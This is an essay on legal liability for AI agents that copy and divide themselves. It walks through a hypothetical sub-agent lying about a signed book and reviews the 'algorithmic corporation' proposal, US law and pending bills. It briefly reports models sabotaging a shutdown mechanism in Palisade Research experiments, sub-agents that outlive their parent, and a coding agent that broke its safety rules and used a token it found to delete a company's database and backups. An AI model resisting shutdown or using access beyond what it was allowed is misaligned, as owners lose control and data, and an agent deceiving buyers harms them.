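For ordinary shopping, giving each person a different fixed identifier at each marketplace seems a better compromise. A marketplace could then ban a cheat and all their agents, and companies couldn't use the identifiers to link a buyer's activity across marketplaces. Someone who cheated once on each marketplace would often get away with it, so reports of serious fraud would still need to go to a body that could link those about the same person.

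## Who is liable when agents copy and divide themselves

Before a court can hold anyone responsible for an agent's actions, somebody has to establish which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that this is hard when agents copy themselves, call on other agents and then disappear. They propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI agents would run, so that victims would have a lasting legal entity to sue.

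### How many agents are there?

Suppose a bookseller uses a software firm's selling agent to clear old stock on a marketplace. The agent creates 50 sub-agents to deal with customers, 30 on one provider's model and 20 on another's. One of the 20 tells a customer that the author signed a book, and the customer buys it for $400. The book is unsigned and worth $100. By the time the customer finds out, the sub-agent no longer exists.

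This case involves 51 agents if we count running copies, two if we count models, and perhaps one if we count by purpose, since they all worked to sell the same stock. The right count depends on why the sub-agent lied. If something in its own conversation misled it, the other 49 sub-agents may be harmless. If the second provider's model tends to exaggerate, the other 19 sub-agents on that model are suspect too. If the main agent told all of them to describe books as signed, the whole group is at fault.

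Counting agents gets harder over time. An agent may receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original is left, and if somebody copies it along the way, both copies share its history. Giving each instance an ID linked to its parent would record this ancestry but wouldn't show which instances were pursuing the same goal. Outsiders can't read that goal from a model's internal numbers or reliably infer it from behavior, since two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

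Some models may treat their copies as part of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. These models resisted more when the prompt said the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence about the models' goals, because small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour for many reasons.

### Thin and thick identity

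The paper distinguishes two kinds of information that might matter in law. The first, "thin" identity, ties each action to a human who may have to answer for it, much as a bank ties a payment to a customer. In the example, it would link the false message to the bookseller and the software firm without anyone needing to count the sub-agents.

"Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent, or a group of agents, with a stable set of goals. The law could then penalise that agent or group directly, for example by taking money it needs for its work.

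The argument for thick identity starts with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart may be liable if it encouraged the crime or could easily have prevented it. But the law also needs to be able to punish the employee, who could have prevented the crime by not committing it. Likewise, an agent's owner often can't foresee or stop a harmful decision, because people use agents to avoid reviewing every decision themselves.

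A penalty also has to reach the right target. The paper describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame, so the law has to punish both to deter them. Fifty sub-agents with a shared goal would resemble the second case, because deleting the one that lied would hardly hinder the rest.

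All of this requires agents, conscious or not, to change their behaviour when the consequences of an action change. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to demonstrate this with real language models, but their paper reports no results from it.

### Whom the customer could sue

The table outlines the customer's possible claims under ordinary US law, which varies between states.

| Defendant | Possible claim | Evidence needed |
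|---|---|---|
| Bookseller (user) | The book doesn't match its description, or fraud | The message and the receipt; for fraud, proof that the bookseller knew of the lie or ordered it |
| Software firm (operator) | Carelessness in designing or supervising the agent | The standing instructions, test results and earlier complaints |
| Model provider | A defective model, or failure to warn about it | Logs showing which model produced the lie, and proof of a fault in that model |
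| Marketplace (service) | Breaking its own promises to buyers, or ignoring known fraud | Its terms, and earlier complaints about the seller |

The simplest claim is for a refund from the bookseller, because a seller has to supply what the description promised, no matter which sub-agent wrote it. Fraud is harder to prove because it generally requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true.

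A buyer may be misled without any agent lying. Suppose the bookseller writes "signed on the first page" in the notes, meaning by a previous owner. One sub-agent shortens this to "signed copy", and another, asked whether the author signed it, says yes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They write that investigators can attribute such harm only to the participating agents together.

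To win against the software firm, the customer would probably have to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care. An instruction to describe every book as rare and signed would be strong evidence. If the firm had tested the agent well and received no complaints, the claim might fail. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

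The claim against a provider depends most on identifying the sub-agent, because there are two providers and only one ran the model that wrote the message. Even if the sub-agent is identified, the other provider's model may have caused the lie if the main agent used it to write the sub-agent's instructions, so the customer would need both sets of logs.

A provider could also reply that its model has many honest uses. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, took a similar view in a 2024 case about an AI writing service. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), he argued that such a provider is liable only when it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. As a dissent in an FTC case, his opinion doesn't decide what a private customer could claim.

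Whether the marketplace is liable may depend on whose words the customer read. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) contrasts a telephone company, which isn't liable for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. In June, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because the court regarded them as Google's own statements. A marketplace that only passed on the sub-agent's message looks more like the telephone company. If the marketplace's own AI had written "signed by the author" at the top of the page, the German court's reasoning would support a claim against the marketplace.

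### The defence that the AI acted by itself

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule, Civil Code section 1714.46 (passed as AB 316), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It could cover the bookseller, the software firm and the providers, but might not cover the marketplace if it used no AI in the sale.

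The law doesn't make any of them automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* shows that they can also present evidence that someone else was at fault. The software firm could therefore blame the bookseller's ambiguous notes, but not the sub-agent's independence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

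That leaves much of the original problem in place. A firm can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its agent did, as long as it doesn't present the agent as the responsible party. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that courts may struggle with ideas such as foreseeability when AI systems behave unpredictably.

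Criminal law may leave a larger gap. The main US hacking law requires intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts without instructions. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might today do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anyone being liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Members of Congress have proposed several changes, none of which is yet law.

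| Proposal | What it would do | Would it help the book's buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Make operators and developers liable for hacking by agents | No, because nobody hacked anything |
| AI LEAD Act | Let people sue developers over defective AI systems | Perhaps, with proof of a defect |
| Draft CLAIM Act | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Perhaps, without proof of carelessness |
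| AI AGENT Act | Have standards for checking an agent's identity and authority | It would help with evidence |

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the first bill as covering both civil and criminal liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the second. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the third would make it easier for outsiders to sue developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the fourth to leave disputes over who pays when an agent follows an ambiguous instruction or exceeds its authority.

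### When a company can't say whose agent it was

The customer may have a good claim and still find that the software firm's records don't connect the sub-agent to anyone. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can happen inside an organisation.

| Failure | How it might look at the software firm |
|---|---|
| Shared credentials | All the firm's selling agents log in to the marketplace through one account |
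| An agent with many users | One agent serves 200 booksellers, and the log doesn't record whose task it was doing |
| A gap in the identity system | Each agent has an ID, but nobody recorded who is responsible for it |

According to the study, all three can be fixed with existing technology. Each agent should have its own login and a named owner, and the log should record the person behind each task. Firms have good reason to keep these records, because a firm without them may be the only party the customer can identify.

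Sub-agents create a further problem if they keep running after the agent that made them stops. The firm might shut down the main agent after the complaint while the 50 sub-agents continue selling. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent also stop its sub-agents, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

Records can also break off between companies. The AUDIT proposal is meant to close this gap by having each company sign its part of a shared record, so that no company could later deny making an entry.

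Agents outside organisations may have no owner on record. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

### A company run by agents

Arbel and colleagues' solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would need identifiable human owners, but AI agents would run it.

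1. The bookseller registers an A-corp, puts money into it and gives the main agent its private "owner" key.
2. The main agent issues each sub-agent an access token with limited powers. One token might allow a sub-agent to answer customers but not to change prices.
3. A public registry lists the A-corp's keys and can also list what each one permits. The marketplace checks every sub-agent's token against it.
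4. If a sub-agent does harm while using a valid token, the law treats the act as the A-corp's own.

The customer could then sue the A-corp without showing which sub-agent lied or which provider ran it. The A-corp couldn't argue that the sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law wouldn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate party. The token wouldn't have prevented the lie, however, because a sub-agent permitted to answer customers can still give false answers.

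This gives the law thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to develop from the A-corp's need for money. Its agents can't do anything without computing power, and every award of damages leaves less money to buy it. The main agent therefore has a reason to give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and to watch the others closely. An A-corp that chooses badly will waste its funds and fail. The authors expect the survivors each to behave like a single agent with coherent goals, without anyone having to inspect a model or count its copies.

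An A-corp with coherent goals may still break the law, because competition rewards whatever makes money. Suppose each of its 50 sub-agents gains $300 by selling one falsely described book. If only five customers notice and get their $300 back, the A-corp keeps $13,500 of the $15,000 and may outcompete an honest rival. Because only one customer in ten notices, a court would have to award at least $3,000 for each proven case to remove the profit.

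The authors don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its registration beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The authors therefore think the law should eventually require agents that take significant public actions to use an A-corp, and require businesses to check for one. A lighter version would start with areas such as finance and healthcare.

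The paper is less clear about who could see the owner's name. It compares changes in an A-corp's ownership to real estate transfers, which are publicly recorded. Elsewhere it compares the A-corp's credential to a payment card, where the bank keeps the cardholder's name private unless legal process compels disclosure. The second version would protect the bookseller's privacy better, but the customer might need a court order to find out who owned the A-corp.

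### Could owners hide behind it?

Several scholars whom Arbel and colleagues discuss would keep responsibility with people and ordinary companies. Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents. Lynn LoPucki called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. US officials and judges have also resisted treating agents as independent actors. Ferguson calls them tools, as the Ninth Circuit did in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

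An incident that Brinsa describes supports this view. In April a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke its written safety rules, but it could delete the data only because it found a powerful access token in an unrelated file and the cloud platform didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. People could have prevented the loss by restricting the agent's access, even if they couldn't predict its decisions.

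An A-corp might also leave victims worse off than they are now. Suppose all 50 customers discover the false descriptions and claim $300 each, or $15,000 in total. If the bookseller has already withdrawn the profits and left $1,500 in the A-corp, each customer gets $30. If the bookseller had traded without a company, the customers could have claimed the rest from the bookseller personally.

Arbel and colleagues reply that owners can still lose their investment under limited liability. Courts can also make owners pay personally, known as "piercing the veil", if a company has too little money, mixes its funds with theirs or serves as a cover for fraud. Anyone who ordered the lie, or carelessly built the agent that told it, would remain liable. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules firmly. They favour limited liability at first, partly because it would encourage people to register,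 but would accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed a need for it.

That is a reasonable answer for large losses, but a customer who has lost $300 is unlikely to go through a second legal dispute over whether the A-corp had enough money. A compulsory deposit or insurance policy would be simpler. The paper says the cost of funding each A-corp should discourage people from creating too many, but doesn't propose a minimum amount.

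The authors also argue that making an owner pay doesn't deter harm the owner couldn't practicably have prevented. This seems too strong. A bookseller who had to pay for every false description could use fewer sub-agents, choose a more reliable model, or have a person check any claim about a signature. The customer would also get the money back, even if the penalty changed nobody's behaviour.

Holding owners liable works less well when the owner is abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find. An A-corp could help because a court could seize its assets without reaching the owner, but only if the law required the A-corp to keep enough money to pay.
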